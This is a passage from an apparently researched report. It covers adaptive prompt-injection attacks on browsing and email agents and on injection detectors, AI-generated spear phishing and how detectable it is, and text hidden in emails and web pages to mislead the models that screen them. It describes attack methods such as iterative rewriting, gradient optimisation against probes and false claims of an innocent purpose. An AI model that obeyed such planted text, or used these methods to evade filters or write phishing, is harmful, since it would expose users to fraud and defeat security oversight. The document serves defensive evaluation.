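| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 96.86% | 90.03% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% |

The rates for recorded injections are much lower than those at which some of the same models followed injections in the team's earlier test. The earlier test counted partial compliance, while in this one the attacker had to reach a goal set in advance.

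The agents' results on the recorded injections poorly predicted their results under adaptive attack. GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate on the recorded injections, but the revised attacks succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Sonnet 5. Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 both had a rate of 0.59% on the recorded injections, but Kimi K2 was the most vulnerable of the seven agents to the revised attacks.

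For 284 of the tasks, the program found a successful attack on every agent. It revised the injection separately for each agent, so a single text might not work on all seven.

### The same attack with a detector in front

These results show how well agents resist attacks without a detector. To measure what a detector adds, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, using their own classifier, BrowseSafe-Guard, to check each page first. If the classifier flagged a page, the agent received a notice that the page was blocked and carried on with its task.

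| Attempts allowed | ASR without BrowseSafe-Guard | ASR with BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (recorded injection) | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% |

BrowseSafe-Guard cut the attacker's success rate by about two thirds on the first attempt, by a quarter after eight attempts and by a tenth after 64. It raised the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0, with each failed case counted as 64 attempts. For attacks that had to change something in the sandbox, it reduced the final attack success rate from 82% to 67%.

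Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 came from pages that the classifier had let through. The other 14 succeeded even though the page was blocked. Some of those aimed only to disrupt the user's task, which blocking the page can do by itself.

A user might not notice that anything had gone wrong. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something in the sandbox, the agent also completed the user's task.

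This result is more convincing because BrowseSafe-Guard's developers had good reason to hope for a better one. But it covers only one classifier protecting one fairly weak agent, on Markdown pages, which the classifier handles less well than HTML. The researchers didn't test the classifier with Sonnet 5, the agent that resisted best.

### PIShield and BASIS

Two of the probes described earlier did much better in their developers' tests. Zou and colleagues gave the attacker white-box access to PIShield's probe and to the models behind the detector and the application. The attacker revised the injected text x′ to minimise

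−log(1 − p(x′)) + λ · ℓ(y, f(u, x′))

Here p(x′) is the probe's estimated probability of an injection, so the first term is small when the probe classifies the text as clean. The second term is small when the application's model f, given its instruction u, is likely to produce the attacker's chosen output y. The weight λ, which balances the two terms, was 1.

The attacker made 100 rounds of revisions to 100 examples from each of four test sets. PIShield missed 2% of the attacks in one set and none in the others. Zou and colleagues suggest that changes that make a model obey an injection also make the injection easier to detect.

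This was a serious test in one respect, because the attacker optimised directly against the probe. But it used a kind of gradient-based search that Nasr and colleagues consider unreliable on text. They note that the original version of the method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each. DataSentinel had also passed a gradient-based test, missing almost no attacks, but an attacker model that wrote ordinary sentences later got past it every time. Three of DataSentinel's developers also worked on PIShield.

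On both models Gupta and Tembey tested, PIShield was worse at recognising successful attacks than failed ones. This is evidence against a general conflict between making a model obey an injection and avoiding detection, because such a conflict should make successful attacks easier to detect. However, nobody had written these attacks to evade PIShield.

For BASIS, Qin and colleagues assumed that an attacker would normally have no access to the model's internal states, but in their adaptive tests they let the attacker see the probes' scores. They used two published attack methods, one gradient-based and one that evolves readable text. They report that BASIS remained a strong defence against eight types of attack, including these two.

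BASIS rejects an input only when both of its probes flag it, so an attacker needs to evade only one. The attacker can either hide the injection or make it look like one that the model will ignore. An independent test should therefore attack each probe separately.

Outside testers would also bring methods that the developers didn't think of, and they would have no reason to stop early. They could have people and language models rewrite the injections over hundreds of attempts, and count an attack as successful only if the text passes the detector and makes the application follow the injected instructions. They should report the false-positive rate at the same threshold, since a detector can look robust by flagging almost everything. PIShield's code is public, so anyone with a suitable processor could start. Nasr and colleagues urge developers to make such access easy and to spend time trying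 to break their own defences by hand. They add that no such test can prove a defence secure, since it can show at most that a determined attempt failed.

### Attackers who see less

Real attackers rarely see a detector's confidence score, and a service can limit how often they try. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed a well-resourced attacker, and their stated aim was to find out whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. Their success rates therefore don't estimate how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

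But an attacker can succeed without the scores. The contest participants didn't know which defences they faced, or whether they faced any, and they still beat every challenge. In the test of BrowseSafe-Guard, the feedback came from the agent's behaviour, and Chen and colleagues don't mention any access to the classifier's score. TheMailer's loop for phishing uses even less feedback.

An attacker also does not need unlimited queries. In the search on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took between 20 and 46 attempts, depending on the defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. This search received scores, so an attacker without them would probably need more attempts.

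Limits on queries also don't stop an attacker who practises elsewhere. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's classifier are free to download, so anyone can run them privately and read every score. An attacker can also open an ordinary account with the service and test injections on their own mail. A company can reduce this advantage by keeping its detector private and watching for repeated near-misses.

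The objection is stronger for what the attacker knows about the victim. Contest participants could read the user's request and watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. BrowseSafe-Adapt revised each injection for one known request on one known page. Someone who plants text on a public website doesn't know what a visitor will ask an agent to do, and may never learn why an attempt failed. Injections written under those conditions would probably succeed less often, but neither study measured how much less.

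*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from a setting closer to real use. It presents a dataset of attacks from a public contest on an email assistant, which the paper describes as realistic and adaptive. As noted earlier, only 0.814% of first-phase submissions fully succeeded, but an attacker can try many times. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 91% chance in 300. Independence is an unrealistic assumption, because some participants were surely much better than others and some versions of the assistant may have been harder to attack. A skilled attacker could need far fewer attempts, and a beginner might never succeed.

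### Attacks that nobody revised

Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their results support this for only some detectors. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the recorded attack's success rate from 30% to zero and Protect AI's classifier halved it, while PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly changed it.

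BrowseSafe-Guard provides better evidence. It blocked 94.5% of pages with unrevised injections. Most injections on the public web are copies of a few dozen templates, so a detector that blocks copies stops most of the injections an agent is likely to encounter there.

Chen and colleagues' classifier blocked nearly 95% of the pages, but that figure somewhat overstates the protection. The unrevised injections succeeded on 41 of the 1,024 tasks without the classifier and on 14 with it, a reduction of only about two thirds. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the injections most likely to work on an agent are also more likely than average to get past the detector.

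## How well do language models detect AI-written phishing?

Some language models detect AI-written phishing very well and others miss most of it. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 301 AI-written phishing emails, while GPT-4o flagged fewer than one in five. The experiment included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to estimate reliably how often either model would flag ordinary mail. Smaller classifiers and spam filters mostly do worse on AI-written mail than on human-written mail. Knowing that a model wrote a message also doesn't help much in deciding whether it is malicious.

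### What a mail filter can examine

A mail filter can use several kinds of evidence, and AI writing affects some of them much more than others.

| Signal | What the filter checks | What AI writing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sender authentication | Whether the message really came from the domain in its address | Nothing |
| Links | Where they lead, and whether the site has appeared in earlier attacks | Little: a model can invent a web address, but someone still has to register it |
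| Attachments | Whether a file hides a program or a fake login page | Something: a model can write or disguise the code |
| Relationship history | Whether the sender and recipient have corresponded before, and about what | Nothing in the records, though a model can mention a real colleague or project |
| Wording | Spelling, urgency, requests for passwords or money, resemblance to known phishing | Almost everything |

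Sender authentication relies on published records in which a domain's owner lists the servers allowed to send its mail and provides a key for checking its digital signatures. This makes it hard to forge a bank's exact address, but an attacker can still register a similar domain and authenticate it correctly. A message from a mailbox that the attacker has broken into also passes the check, and the mailbox's owner may have a real history of correspondence with the recipient. In these cases, the wording and the request matter more.

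### 101 volunteers

In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent AI-written phishing to people and then asked language models to detect it. They recruited 101 people around universities by offering a $5 gift card, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Each person received one of four kinds of message, chosen at random, and the researchers recorded who clicked the link.

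| Email | How the team made it | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Text adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Human expert | One email for the whole group, offering a place on a research project | 54% |
| Fully automated | A model researched each person and wrote a personal email | 54% |
| Automated with human help | The same, but two researchers could correct the research or the text | 56% |

In the automated groups, GPT-4o searched the web for each person and compiled a profile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote the email. The profiles were accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases. The researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails in the last group, usually by only a word or two. Doing the whole job by hand for four people took them about 34 minutes per person. Full automation cost about four cents per email.

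Each group had only about 25 people, so the 12% rate represents three clicks and the other rates represent 13 or 14. The 95% confidence interval for full automation runs from about 35% to 71%. The results are compatible with a real difference of 25 percentage points in either direction, so the experiment does not establish that the model equalled the experts. A formatting mistake also turned a long block of text into a link in 11 of the expert group's 24 emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended.

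The control emails were a weak baseline. Mail services had rejected some of the original spam, so the team softened the text until every service they tested accepted it, which left a generic invitation to a workshop that charged a fee. Comparing that invitation with a message about someone's own research mostly measures the value of personal detail, which a human attacker with enough time could also supply. The four-cent price is probably more important than the click rate, because it lets attackers afford personal detail for ordinary targets.

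Other experiments have produced very different click rates. *A systematic literature review of large language models in phishing attack generation* (Sivaneswaran, Hewage and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at a university with about 9,000 staff, where 12.7% of recipients clicked the link in AI-written emails and 5.1% entered data, compared with 10.1% and 3.6% for emails by security professionals. It also describes an earlier experiment by Heiding and others with 112 participants. Emails by GPT-4 got 30–44% of recipients to click, while emails by people following a set of phishing guidelines got 69–79%. Models may well have caught up with experts between the two experiments, but the improvement is hard to measure with groups this small.

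Chen and colleagues, whose review of 56 phishing studies appeared earlier (they are not the team behind BrowseSafe++), nevertheless repeat an industry claim that AI-enabled phishing operations achieve click rates of up to 54%, against roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Both figures match the results from the 101 volunteers, so the claim probably comes from that study and not from independent data on real attacks.

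### 381 emails, 18 of them legitimate

Heiding's team first tested detection with five models and 20 emails. They asked each model what an email was for and, separately, how suspicious it was. Models caught more phishing when asked about suspicion. The team concluded that asking about suspicion did not increase false alarms, but they also report that Mistral flagged many legitimate emails when asked that question, so the conclusion can't hold for every model.

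They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o a larger set of 381 emails. Each model used the sender's address, the subject and the body to give each email a suspicion score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counted as a flag.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 11% | 0% |
| AI-written, from the click experiment | 51 | 15% | 100% |
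| AI-written by five models, for invented people | 250 | 2–50% | 100% |
| Conventional phishing | 53 | 69% | 81% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 55% | 100% |

Heiding and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 97.25% for Claude, but this is recall, since it covers only the 363 phishing emails. All ten emails that Claude missed were conventional phishing, some dating back to 2007. These should have been the easiest to recognise, and the team could not explain why Claude missed them.

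A different threshold would not have helped GPT-4o. It gave the emails that Claude wrote for invented people an average score of 24, only slightly above the 22 it gave legitimate mail. It did best on emails by GPT-3.5, the oldest of the five models, and flagged half of them. This may be because GPT-4o relied on the quality of the writing. When asked for its reasons, Claude often mentioned the sender's address. If the address gave these emails away, Claude's success depended partly on a signal that AI writing doesn't change. Repeating the test without the address would show how much.

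The false-positive rate is the main weakness. Claude flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but a detector with a true rate of f would also flag none of them with probability

(1 − f)¹⁸

which is still 5% when f is 15%. So the result is compatible with any false-positive rate up to about 15%. If one email in a hundred is phishing, precision could then be anywhere from 6% to 100%. The 18 emails also came from the researchers' own inboxes, and 250 of the phishing emails came from a single prompt template, so the set is less varied than its size suggests.

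Both models date from 2024, and current models may rank quite differently. The team estimates that screening 1,000 emails costs between $3.36 with GPT-5 and $8.94 with Claude Opus. They think most models would already prevent more in losses than they cost to run, but their calculation leaves out the cost of false alarms. It also assumes that the model doesn't obey any instructions hidden in the message it is judging.

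Commercial filters did poorly against the same emails. Heiding's team sent them from newly bought domains with no special exemption, and the filters blocked none of the AI-written ones. This is evidence about small campaigns, since the team sent only about 50 such emails, in batches of ten. A criminal sending thousands would give a filter much more evidence, such as a sudden surge of mail from a new domain.

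### Ten detectors tested as released

Chen and colleagues tested many more messages, but with smaller and mostly older kinds of detector. They ran five detectors from academic papers and five they class as industrial, all as released, without retraining. The industrial group includes SpamAssassin and Rspamd, two widely used open-source spam filters. Two others seem to be projects from individual accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub. None of the five is a large mail provider's filter.

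They used public datasets from the past three years that, according to the available documentation, none of the detectors had trained on. Phishing and legitimate messages were not equally common in these datasets, so they compared detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of phishing messages the detector flags, and FN is the number it misses. FP is the number of legitimate messages it flags, and TN is the number it lets through. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and negative for one that does worse than chance.

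They did not rely on F1 because a useless detector can score highly on it when most of the test emails are phishing. Suppose a test contains 900 phishing emails and 100 legitimate ones, and a detector flags 90% of each at random. It flags 810 phishing emails and 90 legitimate ones, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. Its MCC is zero, because TP × TN and FP × FN are both 8,100. Some test sets used in phishing research, like the 381 emails above, are mostly phishing.

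Nine of the ten detectors had a lower MCC on AI-written mail than on human-written mail. SecureNet, the best on human-written mail, scored 0.78 there and 0.53 on AI-written mail. The exception, an open-source tool called Phishing Email Agent, scored poorly on both, with 0.22 on human-written mail and 0.27 on AI-written mail.

The human-written and AI-written messages came from different datasets, with different topics and kinds of attack, and Chen and colleagues say they could not separate the effect of authorship from these other differences. The results therefore don't establish that AI writing made the mail harder to classify. MCC also depends on the proportion of messages that are phishing. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% has an MCC of 0.80 when half the messages are phishing, but only 0.62 when a tenth are. If the two datasets had different proportions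 of phishing, that alone could explain part of the change.

### Rewriting the same message

A 2024 study of old advance-fee scams, summarised by Sivaneswaran and colleagues, gave early evidence that AI rewriting helps scam emails evade filters. After GPT-4o rephrased the emails, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 92.0% for Gmail's filter, from 96.8% to 89.8% for SpamAssassin and from 95.9% to 93.0% for Proofpoint, a commercial product. These losses are modest, and the results cover only one model and the filters of that time.

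Newer results show that the effect of rewriting on detection depends on both the rewriting method and the detector. Chen and colleagues had models rewrite each of 1,600 phishing messages in three ways. One method mostly replaced words with synonyms, another followed fixed rules, and the third let the model rewrite freely as long as it kept names and other details consistent. Each method started with the same messages, so the differences in detection must come from the rewriting.

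In a separate test, the researchers kept the prompts and procedure the same and changed only the model that wrote the phishing. The table gives the MCC of four detectors for two of the rewriting methods and four of the six models.

| Detector | Synonyms | Free rewriting | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4 | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
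| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

ScamLLM performed at chance on freely rewritten messages, but SpamAssassin did better on these than on messages reworded with synonyms. SecureNet did well on emails written by Llama but badly on those written by Claude. Success at detecting one model's phishing is therefore weak evidence of success on another's, and an attacker can easily switch models.

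Chen and colleagues also looked for features that the missed messages shared. SecureNet and another detector, PhishingV3, disagreed about many of them. Compared with the phishing that both caught, the phishing that only SecureNet caught was less likely to contain urgent language (by 23–41 percentage points, depending on the model that wrote it), a reference to a login or account (17–34 points) or a request to submit information (17–28 points). Conversational wording made no significant difference. The messages that detectors missed after free rewriting showed the same pattern.

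These are correlations, but a simple explanation may be that detectors learn to associate phishing with phrases like "urgent" and "verify your account", and a language model can write the same request without them. A better detector would identify what the reader is being asked to do and whether the sender has a legitimate reason to ask. The text often makes the request clear, but judging its legitimacy usually requires the sender's address and the history between sender and recipient. Chen and colleagues' text-based benchmark largely leaves these out, so the same detectors might do better as part of a complete mail filter.

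### Old mail and old models

The wider literature offers weaker evidence than its accuracy figures suggest. Sivaneswaran and colleagues searched five academic databases for work published between January 2023 and April 2025 and kept 36 of 142 records. They concluded that language models often detect phishing better than older machine-learning methods and sometimes as well as people.

But the studies used different data, so when two report different accuracies, the reason may be the model, the prompt or the emails. Six of the phishing email studies used collections that researchers assembled by hand, four used synthetic messages, and only four used the most popular public collection. The models are also old. Most of the email studies tested versions of GPT, mainly GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the review stops in April 2025, so it covers no models from 2026.

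Public collections have a different problem because their legitimate and phishing emails can come from different periods. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) trained several conventional classifiers. They first corrected misspellings and split words that had been run together, since phishers use both tricks to evade filters. Their legitimate emails came from Enron, an American energy company, and dated from 1997 to 2002, while their phishing emails dated from 2005 to 2024.

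A classifier could score well on this data by recognising the period or the company. It might learn that an email about gas contracts is safe and one about an online account is not, because few people at Enron had online accounts to discuss. Fomin's injection detectors relied on a similar shortcut with Enron emails. To imitate real use, Kulal and colleagues ran a second test on newer phishing, but they paired it with more Enron mail from 2001 and 2002, which widened the time gap between the safe emails and the phishing.

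The reported accuracy in that second test is 94.26%, and the F1 is 84.39%. If both numbers belong to the same classifier, they imply that it missed about 310 of the 4,491 phishing emails and flagged about 1,240 of the 22,458 legitimate ones. That is a recall of 93% and a false-positive rate of 5.5%. One email in six in this test was phishing. If only one in a hundred were, the same error rates would give a precision of about 15%.

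Kulal and colleagues also tested their classifiers on phishing they had generated with ChatGPT and Llama. This test is useful, but it doesn't measure how a classifier treats legitimate mail of the same period and style. A better test would use phishing and legitimate mail from the same organisations and months, with AI-written examples of both.

### Does it help to know that AI wrote the message?

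KnowBe4, a company that sells anti-phishing training, claims that 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed showed signs of AI use. Like the other vendor figures, this one depends on an unknown error rate. Even if it is accurate, we can't tell from it how well a filter could use those signs to detect phishing, because it doesn't cover how many legitimate emails also show them.

Let a be the share of malicious mail that AI wrote, b the share of legitimate mail that AI wrote, and p the share of all mail that is malicious. Once the filter knows that AI wrote a message, the odds that it is malicious are

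(a / b) × (p / (1 − p))

The second factor is the odds that a message is malicious before we know whether AI wrote it, so learning that AI wrote it multiplies those odds by a / b. The table assumes that 1% of mail is malicious and that AI wrote 80% of that malicious mail. The last column assumes that we rely on a detector of AI writing with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, instead of knowing for certain who wrote each message.

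| Legitimate mail written by AI | a / b | Chance of malice if AI wrote it | Chance of malice if the detector flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 13.9% | 7.0% |
| 20% | 4 | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| 40% | 2 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

When few honest senders use AI, AI authorship is a useful warning sign, though most flagged messages would still be legitimate. If honest senders use AI for 40% of their mail, a flag from a perfect detector only raises the chance that a message is malicious from 1% to 2%. If they use it as much as criminals do, AI authorship doesn't help identify malicious messages, and if they use it more, an AI-written message is slightly less likely to be malicious than one written by a person. These shares are invented, but the conclusion depends only on the ratio of criminals' AI use to honest senders', which falls as more people draft their mail with AI.

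Measurements by Chen and colleagues suggest that a similar dilution affects persuasive language. They used a model to score messages for pairs of persuasion techniques, such as appealing to authority and being likeable. In human-written mail, every pair scored higher in phishing than in legitimate messages. In AI-written mail, only two of 21 pairs scored higher in phishing, both slightly, while 12 scored slightly higher in legitimate messages.

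To see why, they compared how much each score rose between human-written and AI-written mail:

κ = (rise in phishing) − (rise in legitimate mail)

Each rise is the difference between the median scores, and κ is the rise in phishing minus the rise in legitimate mail. A positive κ would mean that AI writing makes phishing in particular more persuasive, but κ was negative for most pairs. The likeability score, for example, rose by 0.70 in phishing and by 0.81 in legitimate mail, so κ was −0.11. AI made phishing more persuasive, but it improved legitimate mail even more, and the difference that a detector could have used largely disappeared.

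If a supplier who always writes two blunt lines suddenly sends three polished paragraphs asking for payment to a new account, the change in style is worth noticing, but the supplier may have started using a writing assistant. The new account number is much better evidence of phishing, and a phone call to the supplier can settle whether the request is real, whoever wrote the email.

Knowing whether AI wrote a phishing message matters for other purposes. Researchers need this information to measure how much phishing is AI-written, and a company that runs a language model needs it to find out whether criminals are using its service.

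### Detectors of AI writing

Most detectors of AI writing look for differences in style. The studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed found that AI-written phishing has fewer spelling mistakes, less punctuation, and more verbs and pronouns than human-written phishing. Careful emails have many of these features too, so a detector that relies on them may flag people who write well.

One of the ten detectors in their benchmark is a style-based classifier by Opara and colleagues, for which Heiding and colleagues cite an accuracy of 96%. In the benchmark, it caught 87.8% of the phishing that DeepSeek wrote, while SecureNet caught only 7.4%. But its MCC was just 0.20, about the same as SecureNet's, so it must have flagged a lot of legitimate mail too. Its MCC was between 0.15 and 0.23 on the other five models' phishing, and zero on freely rewritten messages. The classifier may have learned to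 recognise a style instead of an attack, though nobody has tested this directly.

General language models are not much better at the task. Heiding's team asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o how likely it was that AI had written each of their 381 emails. Both were fairly good at this, but less accurate than Claude was at judging whether an email was suspicious. Claude recognised text by GPT-3.5 more easily than text by newer models, which suggests that the task is becoming harder. An attacker can also rewrite a message by hand.

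### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model leaves in its text on purpose. In one common design, a secret key selects a share γ of the vocabulary before each token, and the model slightly favours the selected tokens. Anyone with the key can count how many of a message's T tokens came from the selected lists. If that number is g, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

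Ordinary text should give a z near zero. Suppose γ is one half and the watermarked model picks tokens from the lists 70% of the time. In a 200-token email, about 140 tokens would come from the lists, which gives a z of 5.7. Ordinary text would reach that by chance less than once in 100 million messages. A 40-token payment request would give a z of only 2.5, which about 0.6% of ordinary messages would also reach. That is too many false alarms for a busy mailbox, and short requests are typical of business email compromise.

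Rewriting a message also weakens a watermark's pattern, and an attacker who runs an open model can leave the watermark out. Even a perfect watermark would identify only the model that wrote the text. Mail that honest customers write with that model would carry the same mark, so the table of odds above would apply to watermark detection too.

Chen and colleagues describe a different kind of mark, which might reveal intent. Pang and others train a model to add a hidden tag to its output when the request looks like phishing. A mail filter that can detect the tag could then block the message, while ordinary mail from the same model would have no tag. The method works only if the attacker uses a model trained this way and the model detects that the request is for phishing. Detecting this is difficult because, as Heiding's team point out, a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only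 in the sender's intent.

The company running the model is better placed to detect phishing than the mail filter, because it can see the requests as well as the resulting text. An attacker who asks for one harmless-looking piece at a time may reveal the plan over several requests. Only three of the 18 defences in Chen and colleagues' review act at this stage, while the other 15 examine the finished message. Screening requests would not affect criminals who run their own models, but it could stop customers of the phishing kit TheMailer, who use commercial ones.

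### Traces in malicious code

Code written by a language model can have recognisable features, such as long descriptive names or comments that explain obvious steps. Microsoft's analysts relied on such evidence in the password-stealing campaign described earlier.

Like AI-written text, AI-written code is weak evidence of malice, because honest programmers also use language models. An email attachment that secretly sends the reader to a fake login page is suspicious whoever programmed it, and a filter can detect that behaviour by opening the file in an isolated environment. The traces a model leaves in code are more useful for connecting attacks. If the same unusual names and layout appear in files from several senders, an analyst can group the messages into one campaign and block the rest. This method stops working once the attacker has the model rewrite the code in a different way.

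## Can a message manipulate the model that screens it?

A phishing message can manipulate the language model that screens it, at least in experiments. In one test, text planted in phishing pages led GPT-5 to give a wrong or unusable verdict 40% of the time. In another test, injections in phishing emails rarely worked. Real phishing emails have carried text aimed at AI filters since at least August 2025, but there is little evidence that it worked.

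### One email, several readers

A language model that screens a message receives it alongside the operator's instructions to look for phishing, so the sender can include new instructions in the message. Such instructions can't manipulate a filter that only counts suspicious words, because it doesn't follow instructions, although an attacker can still avoid the words it counts.

An attacker can include text in an email that is meant for the screening model and that the recipient won't see. Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint told IEEE Spectrum that the email standard provides for headers, plain text and HTML, some of which users never see. A mail program usually displays the HTML version, while a screening model may receive everything.

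Sublime Security's *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* describes an email that showed the recipient a button for reviewing a document and an expiration date for the link. Below a large blank space, the email included an unrelated customer-support conversation, a common trick for making scanners classify a message as ordinary business mail. It also contained a prompt injection aimed at AI-based detection.

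An attacker can include text in a message that instructs the screening model to return a particular verdict, or that makes a false claim the model accepts as evidence. Such text can also make the model refuse to answer or give an answer that the surrounding software can't read. Some attackers instead pad the message with harmless text so that the whole looks less like phishing. Padding contains no instructions, so it isn't prompt injection as defined here, although some vendors call it that.

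### Injection, rewording and translation

In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) tested three models prompted to detect phishing, using a framework they call LLM-PEA. They report over 90% accuracy on ordinary email, but only two of the three models reached that level.

They then had GPT-4o reword 189 phishing emails in a professional style and added six different injections to each reworded email, one at a time. In a separate test, they added a single injection to 1,000 phishing emails in their original wording. Finally, they translated 170 legitimate emails and nine phishing emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi.

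| Test | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 2,000 emails, half of them phishing | 95% | 94% | 88% |
| Phishing missed after rewording | 4.2% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Phishing missed after rewording and injection | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Phishing missed with original wording and injection | 4.2% | 1.3% | 12.3% |
| FPR, English | 10.0% | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| FPR, average of the three translations | 13.7% | 24.1% | 43.3% |

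For two of the models, the injections seem to have backfired. Claude missed 24 of the 189 reworded emails. If the six injections had made no difference, it would have missed about 144 of the 1,134 combinations of email and injection, but it missed only 33. GPT-4o missed 13 instead of the expected 48. An email that tells its reader to classify it as safe is suspicious, so the injection probably made these models more likely to flag it. On Grok-3, which had missed none of the reworded emails, the injections succeeded 18 times.

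Grok-3's 12.3% in the other injection test is harder to interpret because Hasan and colleagues don't report how many of those 1,000 emails each model missed without the injection. Some of the misses may have had another cause. Their conclusion mentions attack success rates of 10–40%, but only two of the nine rates for rewording and injection reach 10%, and none exceeds 12.7%.

Every model caught at least eight of the nine phishing emails in each language, so translation didn't help them get through. It did increase false alarms, and Claude flagged about ten times as many legitimate emails as it did in English. The emails were machine-translated, and awkward phrasing may have made some of them look suspicious. But if the result holds for emails that people write in these languages, a filter that works well in English could block many legitimate ones.

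### Claims that look like evidence

Injections worked far better against models that screen websites. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands and put 25 messages in eight places on each, including the page title, comments in the code and nearly invisible text. Each model received the page's source code, a screenshot and the address. An attack counted as successful if the model returned anything other than a valid verdict of phishing, including a refusal or an unreadable answer. Without the messages, every model classified every page correctly, so the injections probably caused nearly all the failures.

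The table compares a minimal prompt, a detailed one from earlier research, and InjectDefuser, the team's own defence. The false-positive rates come from 250 legitimate but little-visited websites.

| Model | ASR, minimal prompt | ASR, detailed prompt | ASR, InjectDefuser | FPR, minimal prompt | FPR, InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
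| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

The most successful messages claimed that the page had an innocent purpose, such as research or security training. With the minimal prompt, these worked 58.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 97.3% on Grok 4 Fast. All six injections in Hasan and colleagues' test named the verdict the attacker wanted, which made them easy to recognise. The two studies also used different models and definitions of success, so the kind of message can't explain the whole difference in their results.

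Better separation of instructions from data wouldn't solve the problem of false claims like these. A screening model has to consider a page's statements about itself because they are part of the evidence. A false statement could therefore mislead the model even if it never followed instructions in the page.

InjectDefuser puts the page between unpredictable markers and instructs the model to treat everything inside as untrusted, including claims of an innocent purpose. It can also supply a list of the brand's real domains, and software checks that the model's answer has the required form. In one test, InjectDefuser nearly eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5 but left Llama 4 highly vulnerable, and Gemma 3 began to flag a quarter of legitimate sites. Koide and colleagues also planted three kinds of message in 25 real phishing pages. These attacks succeeded against GPT-5 52.0% of the time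 with the minimal prompt and 8.9% with InjectDefuser. Both tests used a fixed set of messages, so an attacker who revised them after each failure could probably do better.

### The operator's own instructions

The company deploying a screening model can weaken it through the system prompt it writes, even if no attacker tries to manipulate the model. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested how an email agent's system prompt affects its decisions about phishing. The phishing emails were ordinary ones aimed at people and contained no text addressed to the model.

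Litvak ran 11 models with ten system prompts on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing with real malicious links, for 220,000 decisions. For each email, the model had to decide whether to proceed with the links or block them. Most of the models were fast, inexpensive ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, because a company would be more likely to use these to sort mail. The table gives averages over all 11 models for five of the prompts.

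| System prompt | Phishing let through | Legitimate email blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Puts security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balances security and usefulness | 30% | 30% |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% |
| Asks for helpfulness | 40% | 36% |
| Puts efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

GPT-4o-mini's results varied most between prompts. It let through 97% of the phishing when the prompt put efficiency first and less than 1% when the prompt put security first. But with the security-first prompt it also blocked about 83% of legitimate email, so it missed little phishing largely because it blocked most email of either kind.

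A more specific instruction worked much better at first. Litvak told the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain of the links, and GPT-4o-mini then caught 93.7% of the phishing with a false positive rate of 3.8%. An attacker can satisfy this rule by registering one domain and using it for both the sender address and the links. GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1% of the 73 phishing emails that used one domain for both. On average, the models caught 43.1% of these emails with the rule and 81.2% with the minimal prompt.

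The models were following their instructions. Litvak reports that 98% of the longer explanations for missed emails cited matching domains as evidence that the email was legitimate. That figure comes from a keyword search that also counted phrases such as "no red flags", but 65% explicitly cited domain consistency. Some models noticed an odd link and dismissed it because the domains matched.

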